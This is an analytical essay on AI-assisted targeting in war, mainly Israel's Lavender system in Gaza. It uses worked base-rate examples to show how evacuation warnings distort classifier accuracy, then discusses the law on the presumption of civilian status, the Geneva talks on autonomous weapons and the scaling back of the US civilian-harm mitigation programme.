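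A rough calculation shows that Lavender did not wrongly mark 10 percent of Gaza's civilians. In May 2025 an Israeli intelligence database listed 47,653 people as active in the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, according to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*. That is about 2 percent of Gaza's 2.3 million people. Marking a tenth of everyone else would have put about 225,000 civilians on Lavender's list, roughly six times the most it ever held.

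If the precision was 90 percent, Lavender found about 70 percent of the people named in that database and wrongly marked only 0.16 percent of everyone else. That would make it far better than the classifier in the example. The comparison is rough, though, because the database dates from 19 months into the war and is based on captured documents that the reporters couldn't verify.

"Accuracy" has a third meaning, the share of all people whom a classifier labels correctly. This is the least useful one here, because software that labeled nobody in Gaza a fighter would be 98 percent accurate.

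Sampling error is a minor weakness of the precision figure, because even 300 checked cases would give a margin of only about three percentage points. A bigger weakness is what the checkers counted as a correct mark. They looked for affiliation with Hamas, and a source who worked with Lavender's developers told Abraham that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they would have counted a marked ambulance driver as a success. If one in six of the supposedly correct marks was a person like that, only 75 percent of the people marked would really be fighters.

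### Lowering the threshold

The 90 percent figure also applied to one list at one threshold. In Wolf's example, a strict threshold makes 99 percent of marks correct but leaves half of the real targets unmarked. A looser threshold marks more real targets but also more civilians. *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) describes the same trade-off in facial recognition.

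Precision across a whole list can be much higher than precision among the names added by lowering the threshold. Suppose that at a strict threshold the classifier in the invented town marks 1,500 fighters and 80 civilians, a precision of 95 percent. Officers who run out of names lower the threshold until it marks 2,700 fighters and 4,000 civilians, as before. This adds 1,200 fighters and 3,920 civilians, so only 23 percent of the new names are fighters. An officer who trusted the new names because the first list had been checked would be wrong about more than three-quarters of them.

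One of Abraham's sources linked a widening of this kind to evacuation. The army at first gave its tracking programs several thousand names, such as members of Hamas's special forces, and the programs alerted officers when those people entered their homes. Some weeks later it added everyone Lavender had marked. The source said this happened when Israeli brigades had entered Gaza and there were "already fewer uninvolved people" in the north.

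There is some sense in that, because when the base rate rises, weaker evidence is enough to reach the same precision. The source may also have meant only that strikes would now kill fewer bystanders. But estimates of how many people stayed in northern Gaza that autumn ranged from 29 to 75 percent. If 80 percent of the fighters stayed, the odds that someone in the north was a fighter had risen by a factor of between 1.1 and 2.8. An increase of only 1.1 would justify accepting only slightly weaker evidence.

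High precision doesn't limit the number of people wrongly marked. A list of 37,000 that is 90 percent right contains 3,700 mistakes, while a list of 100,000 that is 95 percent right contains 5,000. *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) argues that more precise tools make leaders willing to carry out many more attacks. The essay is a polemic against the war, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on its politics. In the NZ Herald in December 2024, some people familiar with the Israeli army's systems argued that automation had made it easier to produce large numbers of low-level targets quickly.

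### Signs that displacement weakens

The classifier probably works less well after an evacuation than before it, although the examples so far have assumed no change. Many of the signs it uses describe how people live, and an evacuation greatly changes how civilians live.

In peacetime, being a man of military age is a useful sign that someone is a fighter. If practically all fighters are men of that age and a quarter of civilians are, the likelihood ratio is 4. If a cordon like the one at Fallujah keeps these men in and raises their share of the remaining civilians to 62.5 percent, the ratio falls to 1.6, even though the fighters' behavior has not changed.

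Moving house often may also set fighters apart in normal times, because people in hiding move around. After an evacuation warning, almost everyone has moved, and many families in Gaza have done so several times. Phones become less useful for similar reasons. A source who had worked with Lavender said that in war "Palestinians change phones all the time", and that they lose them or give them to a friend or a wife.

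The table gives invented figures for the three signs, as the percentage of each group that shows them.

| Sign | Before: fighters, civilians | Ratio | After: fighters, civilians | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man of military age | 100, 25 | 4 | 100, 62.5 | 1.6 |
| Moves house often | 40, 4 | 10 | 90, 75 | 1.2 |
| Changed phone recently | 50, 10 | 5 | 80, 60 | 1.3 |

If the signs are independent of one another within each group, their ratios multiply. Having all three signs then multiplies a person's odds of being a fighter by 200 before the evacuation and by about 2.6 afterwards. If 7 percent of the remaining population are fighters, software still using the old ratios would give a person with all three a 94 percent chance of being a fighter, when the correct figure is 16 percent.

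Links to known militants are probably weaker evidence too, because crowding puts strangers together. If 25 people share a house with a basement and one is a fighter, the fighter's phone will be near the phones of people who had never met him before the war, night after night. Neighbours who join a WhatsApp group to find water or a lift south may also become linked to a fighter.

Displacement doesn't make a civilian more likely to fire a rocket or to appear in an armed group's own membership records, so a system that relied on signs like these would lose much less accuracy in an evacuation. But such signs are available for fewer people, and Lavender was meant to find junior members whom Israel had not been following.

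The check that the target was a man has the same problem. Suppose half of the 4,000 wrongly marked civilians in the invented town are male. Removing the women and girls leaves 2,700 fighters and 2,000 civilians, so precision rises from 40 to 57 percent. If a cordon has pushed the male share of the wrongly marked civilians to 80 percent, the check raises precision only to 46 percent. It would help even less with software trained on men, which would mostly mark men anyway. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, all of whom would pass the check.

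According to Abraham's sources, by April 2024 the destruction of homes and the displacement of nearly everyone in Gaza had made it harder for the army to rely on its databases and its automatic programs for locating people at home.

### Learning from a list of known members

Human Rights Watch concluded that the tool in the 2023 presentation used positive-unlabelled learning, and Woodcock and Rehak describe Lavender in the same way. With this method, developers have a list of confirmed members and a much larger group of people whose status they don't know, most of them civilians and some of them undiscovered members. They have no confirmed civilians, so they can't count how many civilians their software would wrongly mark. The Lieber Institute's article and Elliott instead describe the method as supervised classification, in which people define or label the categories in advance.

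Positive-unlabelled learning can directly estimate only how likely someone with certain signs is to be on the list. Suppose 1,000 people share a pattern of phone use and contacts, and 90 of them are on the list as known members. If the list contains half of all members, there should be about 180 members among the 1,000, or 18 percent. If it contains only a tenth, there should be about 900, or 90 percent. The data are identical in both cases, so choosing between 18 and 90 percent requires an estimate of how many members there are in total, which is the base rate.

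The calculation also assumes that the known members are typical of the unknown ones. In Gaza they probably weren't, since B. said Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. If commanders were overrepresented on the list, a commander's brother or a ministry official might resemble the people on it more closely than a junior fighter would.

After the evacuation, the software is working on a different population from the one it learned from. If only the proportions of fighters and civilians have changed, and each sign is as common within each group as before, machine-learning researchers call the change label shift. A simple correction is to convert each score to odds, multiply by the new odds that a person in the population is a fighter, and divide by the old ones. In the invented town those odds rose fivefold, so a correct score of 20 percent before the warning should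 become 56 percent after it. An army that skipped this step would underestimate the chance that a person was a fighter.

The way developers build the training data can cause the opposite error. They often train a classifier on equal numbers of fighters and civilians, because software that learns from a population with 2 percent fighters can be right 98 percent of the time by marking nobody as a fighter. A classifier trained on equal numbers starts from a base rate of 50 percent. When it gives someone in the evacuated town a 90 percent chance of being a fighter, the correct figure is 40 percent.

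Under label shift, an army could estimate the new base rate from the share of people the classifier marks. In the example, it marks 15.6 percent of those who remain. Subtracting its false-alarm rate of 10 percent leaves 5.6 points. Dividing that by the 80-point gap between the rates at which it marks fighters and civilians gives 7 percent, the true share of fighters.

This method fails badly once displacement makes civilians look more like fighters. Suppose the false-alarm rate has risen from 10 to 15 percent without anyone noticing. The classifier marks 8,700 people, or 20.2 percent, and the same calculation gives a base rate of nearly 13 percent. The army would take the 2,000 extra false alarms as evidence that more fighters had stayed, and might trust the classifier's marks more.

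An army's records of the people it has killed could mislead it in the same way. An officer in a battalion stationed in Rafah told +972 Magazine that the unit had killed about 100 Palestinians and recorded all of them as terrorists, although only two were armed. Being unarmed doesn't prove that someone is a civilian, but an analyst who estimated the base rate of fighters from those records would get 100 percent. There is no evidence that Lavender learned from such reports, and sources said that the intelligence database counted fighters one by one. The army did not dispute the database's figures when first asked about them, but rejected them three weeks later without explaining why.

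The Rafah case also counts against assuming that soldiers would do better than software. B. trusted a statistical method more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Wolf, too, sees no inherent reason why a system that uses AI should make more false identifications than people working without it.

### Several sources

The army's best reply is that it doesn't attack people on the basis of a single score. Its statement describes analysts who cross-reference several sources and examine each target independently. The legal scholars Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, whom Elliott quotes, call the software "a very preliminary" stage, after which more senior intelligence officers and legal advisers review the recommendations and sometimes send them back.

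This reply is a good one if the sources really are independent, because three mediocre sources can then overcome a low base rate. In the invented town, a mark raises the odds that a person is a fighter from 0.075 to 0.675, which is a 40 percent chance. A second mark, from an equally reliable source whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, multiplies the odds by nine again and raises the chance to 86 percent. A third such mark raises it to 98 percent.

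But several databases may all draw on one source, such as a single phone that supplies a man's location history, contacts and WhatsApp groups. If the phone used to belong to a Hamas member, all three will wrongly link its new owner to Hamas. Suppose the second database confirms 90 percent of the marked fighters but also half of the wrongly marked civilians, because both databases rely on data from the same phones. Its confirmation then multiplies the odds that a marked man is a fighter by only 1.8, which raises the chance from 40 to 55 percent.

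A second source also has to be consulted. Abraham's sources said that nobody was required to look at the raw intelligence for junior targets, whereas the army's statement describes what its directives require. Elliott notes that the army did not explicitly deny the 20-second checks. Checking 37,000 people for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. Spending an hour on each would take 100 analysts 37 days, working ten hours a day.

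Elliott doubts that the legal review was any more thorough. The air force announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of the war, or 36 an hour, and Elliott guesses that about ten lawyers were on duty at a time. That would give each target about 17 minutes of a lawyer's time, which is short but much longer than 20 seconds. Cox replied that not every file needs a lawyer. The figures include buildings and predate the decision to rely on Lavender, so they are weak evidence of how the army checked individual people.

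Two checks can also rely on the same assumption. Suppose the software already uses the evacuated town's higher base rate and marks a man as a fighter. If an analyst then counts his presence after the warning as further evidence, the factor of 5 is applied twice. His apparent chance of being a fighter rises from 40 to 77 percent, although the analyst has learned nothing new about him.

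## Does an unheeded warning reduce the attacker's legal duties?

Military lawyers and humanitarian organisations agree that civilians who ignore a warning are still civilians. They disagree about what an attacker may conclude when people stay, and about how hard it must look for them before striking.

### When staying looks like shielding

The strongest case for reducing a civilian's legal protection because of where they are concerns voluntary human shields, civilians who deliberately place themselves near a military target to deter an attack. If unarmed people gather on a bridge that an army is about to bomb and the pilot turns back, the bridge survives just as if someone had shot the aircraft down. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, has argued that voluntary shields take a direct part in hostilities, which would mean that an attacker does not have to count them when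 judging whether civilian harm was excessive. Israel's Supreme Court took a similar view in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings, holding that civilians whom an armed group forces to act as shields are victims, but that those who do so freely, out of support for the group, take a direct part.

The ICRC's 2009 guidance on direct participation in hostilities sets a narrower test, whether civilians physically obstruct a military operation. People who give fighters cover during a gun battle lose their protection from attack while they do it. People who stand on a bridge to shield it from an air strike remain protected because they do not physically prevent the pilot from hitting it. Under this test, the pilot must still weigh the expected harm to them before attacking the bridge.

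Neither test covers most people who ignore a warning. Even the Israeli court's version applies only to someone serving as a shield, who presumably must know there is something to shield. The families downstairs in the house in al-Jadida may not have known about the explosives above them. Rawda Akkawy's family moved closer to al-Shifa hospital, where Israel said Hamas had its headquarters, because they thought the hospital would protect them. From the air, that could look like shielding. The court's test depends on motive, which an attacker can rarely learn from a person's location.

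Armed groups sometimes try to keep civilians in place, as Hamas did in October 2023 when it urged residents of northern Gaza to stay. Article 51(7) of Additional Protocol I forbids a party to direct the movement of civilians in order to shield military targets, so the appeals broke that rule if shielding was their purpose. But under Article 51(8), one side's violation does not release the other from its duties towards civilians, including the duty to take precautions. Israel and the United States have not joined the treaty, but the ICRC considers it customary law that a party must obey the law of war whether or not its enemy does.

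Article 51(8) doesn't settle how much weight to give the deaths of human shields. Attackers can argue that if every shield counts in full, a defender who breaks the law is rewarded with safer weapons and will do it again. Britain's 2004 military manual partly accepts this argument, letting commanders consider the enemy's unlawful conduct when they judge whether civilian harm is proportionate. The 2015 edition of the US *Law of War Manual* went further. Under it, harm to human shields did not bar an attack, until the Defense Department revised the passage in December 2016.

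Giving less weight to harm to human shields puts them at greater risk, though they may have had no choice, like the villagers whom Islamic State marched into western Mosul. A warning doesn't help the attacker tell unwilling shields from willing ones, because both are still there when it expires.

The Lieber Institute notes that the ICRC, Human Rights Watch and UN experts considered the October 2023 order to evacuate northern Gaza unlawful. If they were right, an army that gave residents less protection because they stayed would have been penalising them for disobeying an order it had no right to give.

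### How strong is the presumption of civilian status?

Under Article 50(1), an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Until July 2023, the US Defense Department denied that any such rule bound it. Its 2015 manual said that customary law contained "no legal presumption of civilian status" and did not stop commanders from acting on the information they had, according to an essay in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series (2023). The department also argued that a presumption could encourage defenders to neglect their duty to keep military targets away from civilians.

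Critics replied that the presumption was widely recognised as customary law, and in March 2022 the department's general counsel, Caroline Krass, promised a congressional committee that she would review the question. The department published its revised manual on 31 July 2023, with a new subsection on feasible precautions to verify targets, according to the Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023). The manual now describes the presumption as a legal duty, under which American commanders must treat a person as protected unless the information available to them indicates otherwise.

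An essay in the Lieber Institute's series criticizes the reversal, questioning whether the presumption is customary law and whether adopting it was prudent. In the same series, a military lawyer objects that doubt "almost always exists in targeting operations" and that the manual does not state how much certainty is enough to overcome the presumption. Every military practitioner the lawyer had spoken to disliked the change. The manual is the department's own guidance, so a later general counsel could undo the change.

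The lawyer's complaint also applies to Article 50(1), since the treaty gives no figure either. The ICRC's 2009 guidance partly answers it by asking for as much certainty as an attacker can reasonably achieve in the circumstances, rather than the certainty of a criminal court. A soldier under fire may have two seconds to decide, but an intelligence officer with a name on a screen usually has longer than the 20 seconds that one officer told Abraham he spent on each person Lavender had marked. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law found the rule on doubt less settled for wars against armed groups. It concluded that an attacker in such a war must assess carefully whether the signs are sufficient to justify an attack, and may not automatically attack anyone who seems dubious.

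Israel is not bound by Article 50(1) as a treaty rule, but its Supreme Court set a similar standard in the 2006 judgment. The court required "information which has been most thoroughly verified" about a civilian's identity and activity, as quoted by Just Security. It also placed a heavy burden of proof on the army and called for careful verification in cases of doubt. In October 2025, defence minister Israel Katz said that those who stayed in Gaza City would be "terrorists and terror supporters", which reverses that burden. Residents would have to prove their innocence, and it is hard to see how someone inside a flat could do that.

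A commander may still treat a person's presence after a warning as one piece of evidence among others, because nothing in Article 50(1) or the American manual forbids it. In the invented town used earlier to illustrate base rates, though, someone who had stayed and whom the classifier had marked still had only a 40 percent chance of being a fighter. A person who is more likely to be a civilian than a fighter is surely a case of doubt, so the missing threshold makes no difference in that case. It matters when a second independent source has also marked the person, which raised the chance to 86 percent in the example, because lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether that is still a case of doubt.

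### May a commander rely on a formula for the number of civilians?

Just Security's essay argues that the Israeli army broke the law by estimating the number of people in a house from phone activity in the surrounding area. According to the essay, the army failed to take feasible precautions because it didn't gather further information that it could have obtained before a strike, and because it ignored evidence that the method was unreliable.

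On gathering information, the essay relies on a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal. The committee concluded in 2000 that commanders must set up an effective intelligence-gathering system. The essay also cites an Israeli government commission on the 2002 killing of the Hamas leader Salah Shehade, in which 14 bystanders died. The commission stressed the need for "positive" intelligence about civilians near a target and found that the attack might not have gone ahead if enough resources had been devoted to examining the likely harm.

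An army could answer that the treaty's duty to verify, in Article 57(2)(a), is about whether the target is military. A separate clause covers bystanders and tells the attacker to refrain from an attack that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm, and the army could argue that a formula's forecast can supply that expectation. Under the rule in the ICRC's customary law study, attackers must also do everything feasible to assess the harm, which answers most of this argument. But the NATO committee also called the duty to do everything feasible "high but not absolute" and left commanders some discretion over which resources to use. Just Security acknowledges that the Israeli and American definitions of precautions omit the treaty's word "all" and its requirement of "constant care".

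The Just Security essay anticipates two defences, that the army lacked better data in the first weeks of the war and that Hamas made precautions harder by using human shields and failing to protect civilians. It accepts that both could be true of some strikes. But it argues that neither gives an attacker general permission to bomb without considering what information was available, because an attacker has to judge what is feasible for each strike. It also argues that the army could have put a camera on any building in Gaza within minutes.

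Its argument about each strike is convincing, but it slightly overstates how reliable observation is. Observers can miss a crowd, as they did in al-Jadida, and a drone can show that a house is crowded much more reliably than it can show that one is empty. Still, an army that had looked would sometimes have seen washing on a roof or people carrying water indoors, which the formula could not take into account.

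The human-shield defence also conflicts with the formula, which assumes that fighters' houses are as empty as neighbouring houses. If the army believed that Hamas fighters kept civilians around them, it should have expected more people in a fighter's house than in the average house nearby.

The Just Security essay's criticism of the army's conduct after strikes has a weaker legal basis. According to press reports it cites, American officers and people inside the Israeli army had warned senior officials that the method was inaccurate, yet the army rarely counted the civilians it had killed. The essay acknowledges that no treaty clearly requires such counts. Eighty-eight states have endorsed a non-binding declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas that encourages them to record civilian casualties. The essay relies instead on the duty of constant care, the phrase missing from Israel's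 definition.

Andersin, writing for the Lieber Institute, makes the more basic objection that proportionality requires human judgement, which statistical output may erode, because a misleadingly high confidence score can lead a commander to trust a wrong recommendation. This danger is real, but it doesn't rule out using statistics in the decision. Proportionality is about expected harm, and any commander who expects harm is estimating it, with or without software. The problem with the Israeli formula is that an average hides the chance that a whole family is at home.

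Just Security sees a use for statistical estimates if armies test them against reconnaissance, drone footage and intelligence from the ground before a strike, then correct the formula with what they learn afterwards. It adds that allies could share the resulting data. The method would keep much of its speed, although the checks would take longest in the crowded areas where an army most needs them.

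### What a warning can lawfully change

If people leave after a warning, an attack that would have been unlawful can become lawful. Suppose an enemy stores weapons in a block of flats where 60 people live, and killing most of them would be excessive. The attacker phones the residents, watches the entrance and counts 55 people leaving. It can now expect to endanger about five people, so the strike may be proportionate. If it had made the calls without watching, it would not know how many people had left and would have no sound basis for lowering the figure from 60 to five.

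People can also return after they leave, as they did in northern Gaza in October 2023. Article 57(2)(b) requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive, so an officer who sees a family go back into the block has to reconsider.

A warning also doesn't replace the other precautions. The attacker must still choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and a smaller bomb may be feasible whether or not anyone left. Warning people may even make more precautions feasible, because an army that has given up surprise will often have more time to check its targets than troops pinned down by snipers. In Gaza, many of the people who left crowded into blocks further south. An attacker that lowers its estimate of the number of civilians in the places people left should also raise its estimate for the places they went.

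### Autonomous weapons and the talks in Geneva

An officer using a decision-support system can ask whether a person's presence after a warning means anything, but an autonomous weapon would act on whatever assumption its makers or users had built in. The 128 countries that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons, have discussed these weapons for more than a decade. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the convention's expert group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, with a set of elements for a possible international instrument.

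The report covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Software like Lavender seems to fall outside that definition as long as a person approves each strike. But the EJIL: Talk! essay points out that, read literally, the definition could also cover parts of a network that only feed information to an autonomous weapon. On that reading, a list of suspected fighters might be covered once an army loaded it into drones that attacked on their own.

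While the group was finishing its report, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, also clarified how the definition applies to groups of targets, according to a United Nations transcript. The definition distinguishes between soldiers picking a particular enemy formation for a weapon to attack and soldiers giving the weapon a category of targets to choose from. On that reading, a weapon instructed to attack any armed man in an evacuated district would count as autonomous.

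The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December working draft, repeats the ban on attacking civilians and forbids weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit. It also calls for limits on the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and for measures against bias in data. It has no rule for cases where a person's status is in doubt, doesn't mention evacuation warnings, and doesn't require an estimate of how many civilians are present. A commander could draw the weapon's "defined perimeter" around a warned town and get no specific guidance from the draft on what to assume about the people inside. The commander would have to rely on the existing law of war, including the disputed presumption.

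Two additions that the ICRC proposed in August would help these people more than a general reminder of the law. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people. Under such a ban, an autonomous weapon could not attack someone for being in an evacuated street, however its classifier labelled them. The paper also proposes restricting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A house becomes a military target only through its use or location, so an autonomous weapon could not attack one.

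The December draft included a limit to "military objects", but by July the chair's draft had dropped the restriction the ICRC wanted. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch did not mention either of the ICRC's additions or any presumption of civilian status when he presented the adopted report. At the same meeting, Austria regretted that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute", and Russia saw no convincing reason for additional restrictions.

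In a submission dated 4 September, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged countries to keep clauses that would allow only humans to change a system's targets and ensure that people could deactivate it. The first clause would prevent a weapon from lowering its own threshold for who counts as a fighter, but officers could still lower it, as they did with Lavender.

Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new obligations. It noted that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I and did not accept that the text reflected settled customary law. Even a final text that repeated the Protocol's rules might therefore leave open whether those rules bind non-parties.

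On 21 November 2026, the convention's members agreed to start work on an international instrument on autonomous weapons over the next two years. The conference's president, Julien Thoni, told reporters that the text uses the word "elaboration" because some countries objected to "negotiate", according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Most countries wanted a legally binding agreement, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia. Thoni expects the coming work to settle which weapons the law of war already forbids and which ones countries can regulate. The convention decides by consensus, so any member can block a rule on how autonomous weapons should treat people who stay behind.

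## What should a targeting system assume about people who remain?

The Geneva talks will take at least two years, but an army can restrict its own targeting software now. The evidence about who stays supports six limits, and each would require an army to give something up.

### What staying may count for

Everyone still in an area after a warning has stayed, so staying cannot distinguish one remaining resident from another. A classifier that adds points for staying adds the same number to a fighter and to a bedridden 88-year-old woman. The warning can change only the base rate, which is the share of fighters among everyone who remains. A system should therefore never count "did not leave" against an individual. An army that has estimated what share of fighters and what share of civilians stay in that area may use those estimates to adjust the base rate, but only once.

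Those estimates will be ranges. Suppose analysts estimate that 30 to 90 percent of fighters and 10 to 30 percent of civilians stayed. Fighters may then have been anywhere from equally likely to nine times as likely to stay. With a range that wide, the army should keep the base rate it had before the warning. If fighters were in fact nine times as likely to stay, the army will overlook some it could have found.

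Even if the software ignores the fact that someone stayed, analysts may still count it against them, and nobody can audit that private judgment. This is a good argument for including the fact in the software openly. A display could partly address the problem by showing the base rate with a note that the figure already accounts for the warning. That would do little to restrain an officer who agrees with Israel Katz that those who stay are terrorists.

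The share of fighters among people who remain can differ greatly even between neighbouring communities, so analysts must estimate it from local evidence. They can ask people who have just left who is still living in their street, and can estimate an armed group's strength from its firing positions and radio traffic. They should give this share as a range, and officers should plan for the lowest figure.

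Suppose fighters make up 5 to 20 percent of the people who remain, and each source is nine times as likely to flag a fighter as a civilian. Someone flagged by two independent sources is 95 percent likely to be a fighter if the share is 20 percent, but only 81 percent likely if it is 5 percent. At 5 percent, an army would need a third source to be right nine times in ten. If each source recognises 90 percent of fighters, requiring a third flag lowers the share of fighters the army can identify from 81 to 73 percent.

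This assumption leans the same way as the law, which treats people as civilians when their status is in doubt. A statistician could call it a bias, because an unbiased forecast would use the middle of the range, but the army can look again the next day at a man it passed over. He may kill somebody in the meantime, which is a reason to work on narrowing the range.

### How many people to expect in a building

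Armies mostly bomb houses they believe are occupied, so a targeting system should base its estimate of how many people are inside on occupied houses, and that estimate should be high. Suppose that of 100 occupied houses, 60 hold four people each, 30 hold ten and 10 hold 25. The average is about eight, but an officer who plans for eight will undercount by 17 people in one house out of ten.

Planning for 25 has a drawback too, because the figure will be too high in 90 houses out of 100 and commanders will refuse lawful strikes. An army lawyer could add that proportionality concerns the harm an attacker expects, and that the best forecast for an occupied house is eight. Both objections are strong if the high estimate is final, but much weaker if officers can lower it by checking who is in the house. An officer who establishes that the house holds a family of four can plan for four, whereas a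 low default gives nobody a reason to check.

Observing a house only helps if the observation is recent. Suppose one house in fifty gains or loses occupants every hour. After 12 hours, about a fifth of an army's information about houses would be out of date. To keep that share below one in twenty, the estimates would have to expire after about two and a half hours, so a sighting of a target at home at eight in the evening could not support a strike at three in the morning. The rate is invented, but an army can measure the real one by watching a sample of houses for a day, and it will be higher while people are fleeing.

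The main drawback is the surveillance time required, since a drone watching one house can't watch another. Observers can also miss a crowd, as they did in al-Jadida, so a report that nobody was seen should lower the estimate only as far as their record of spotting people justifies. Somebody therefore has to test how often they spot people who are hiding.

### Testing on the people the system will meet

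Older people make up about half of the civilians in the Ukrainian-held part of Donetsk region. Software trained on footage of soldiers and healthy passers-by has had few examples of people like them. From the air, a walking stick may resemble a rifle, and someone carrying water cans before dawn may look like someone carrying ammunition. A deaf man will not react to a shouted order, and a woman with bad knees will not run for cover when others do.

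*The risks of autonomous weapons* (2022), an article in the International Review of the Red Cross, examines these weapons in terms of disabled people's rights. Citing the ICRC, it avoids the usual word "lethal" because whether a weapon kills depends on both the weapon and how people use it. Whether a wound is fatal probably also depends on who is hit, since older people near the Ukrainian front seem to survive wounds less often.

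Lawyers have begun to apply the same concern to the rules of war as a whole. *Increasing visibility of persons with disabilities in armed conflict* draws on disabled people's own accounts and argues that those who interpret the rules on attacks must give more weight to the risks disabled people face. The ICRC (2023) says that reading the law of war together with the UN disability convention may help identify the specific barriers they face. In practice, this means developers of target recognition systems have to report error rates for each group.

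An overall false-alarm rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose a classifier wrongly marks as fighters 5 percent of civilians who walk without a stick and 60 percent of those who use one. Its overall false-alarm rate would be below 6 percent in a test where one civilian in a hundred uses a stick, but 16 percent in a town where one in five does.

Small tests of each group are not enough either. If developers film ten people with sticks and the classifier wrongly flags none of them, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26 percent. If it flags none out of 300, they can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent. They would need 300 volunteers with sticks, 300 in wheelchairs and 300 carrying water, filmed from drone height by day and with thermal cameras at night. This would be expensive, but it would cost far less than most weapons programmes. A harder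 problem is that volunteers on a test range do not behave like people under fire, so a good result is necessary before the system is used in an evacuated town but doesn't guarantee safety there.

### Comparing predictions with what happened

An army should investigate a random sample of its strikes, compare the number of people who were present with the number predicted, and decide in advance how large a difference will make it stop relying on the predictions. If the estimates for 20 sampled strikes total 40 people and investigators find that 130 were there, officers should go back to checking houses individually until analysts have corrected the method. The army should check the software's labels the same way, and if too many of the people marked turn out to have been civilians, it should raise the threshold for marking someone or stop using the tool.

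Suspending the system in the middle of an offensive would hurt, and soldiers could reasonably ask what to use in the meantime. Investigators may also be unable to reach a site held by the enemy, which has a stake in the count. But an army that relies only on its own count risks undercounting. In Mosul, the US-led coalition accepted responsibility for far fewer civilian deaths than UN monitors recorded from air strikes, though some of those strikes were Iraqi. Software checked against the lower figure would look better than it was. Interviews with people who have fled, satellite images and hospital records can supplement the army's own findings, even when nobody can visit the site.

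### The American plan to reduce civilian harm

The United States had started to build the staff and records that such a comparison needs. In 2022, after press reports of botched air strikes in Afghanistan and Syria, the Pentagon published a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, with 11 objectives and 133 actions over four years. The plan called for teams at the military's main commands to study the civilian environment and assess harm, according to Just Security. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. A shared data platform for civilian harm was due to start that October.

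Fifteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified staff for the programme, and the steering committee did not decide which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024. Pete Hegseth, who became defence secretary in January 2025, asked the top commanders about cutting the programme. They advised keeping it, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). In March 2025 officials told staff that the policy office and the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which handled training and procedures, would close, according to Ismay and Khan's *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm* in The New York Times.

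Hegseth had still announced no decision by April 2026, but the department's components had already ended funding for the data platform, stopped holding steering committee meetings, and lost or reassigned many of the staff. None of the 11 objectives was complete when the plan's last year ended. The centre went from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to a report shared with The Intercept (2026), and the Pentagon scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and began developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. If the assistant relies mainly on the attacker's own file to assess a strike, it will tend to repeat the estimate that the assessment is meant to check.

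Federal law requires the Pentagon to have a civilian-harm policy and to run the centre. The Inspector General warned that the department might not be complying with that policy and recommended a plan to ensure compliance, but the under secretary for policy saw no need for one.

It is hard to say how many deaths the cuts have caused. The Pentagon counted 153 civilians killed by its operations in 2025, excluding people killed in strikes on boats (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026). On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an attack on a school in the town of Minab killed more than 150 people, 120 of them children. *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) attributes the attack to the United States and argues that the retreat from the plan has contributed to more civilian casualties. A former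 adviser to the programme told ProPublica that he couldn't help thinking of what-ifs. But the cuts came shortly before a large new war, which would have killed more civilians anyway, and nobody has shown that a full staff would have prevented the Minab attack.

Defense One reported in August 2026 that the backlash might lead to a partial restoration. But *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that the United States sent no delegation in September when a civilian-protection group it had co-founded met at NATO headquarters.

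### Directive 3000.09

A separate document, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, sets out American policy on autonomous weapons. It calls for testing under realistic conditions and for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Neither the directive nor any other official text defines that phrase. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the setting.

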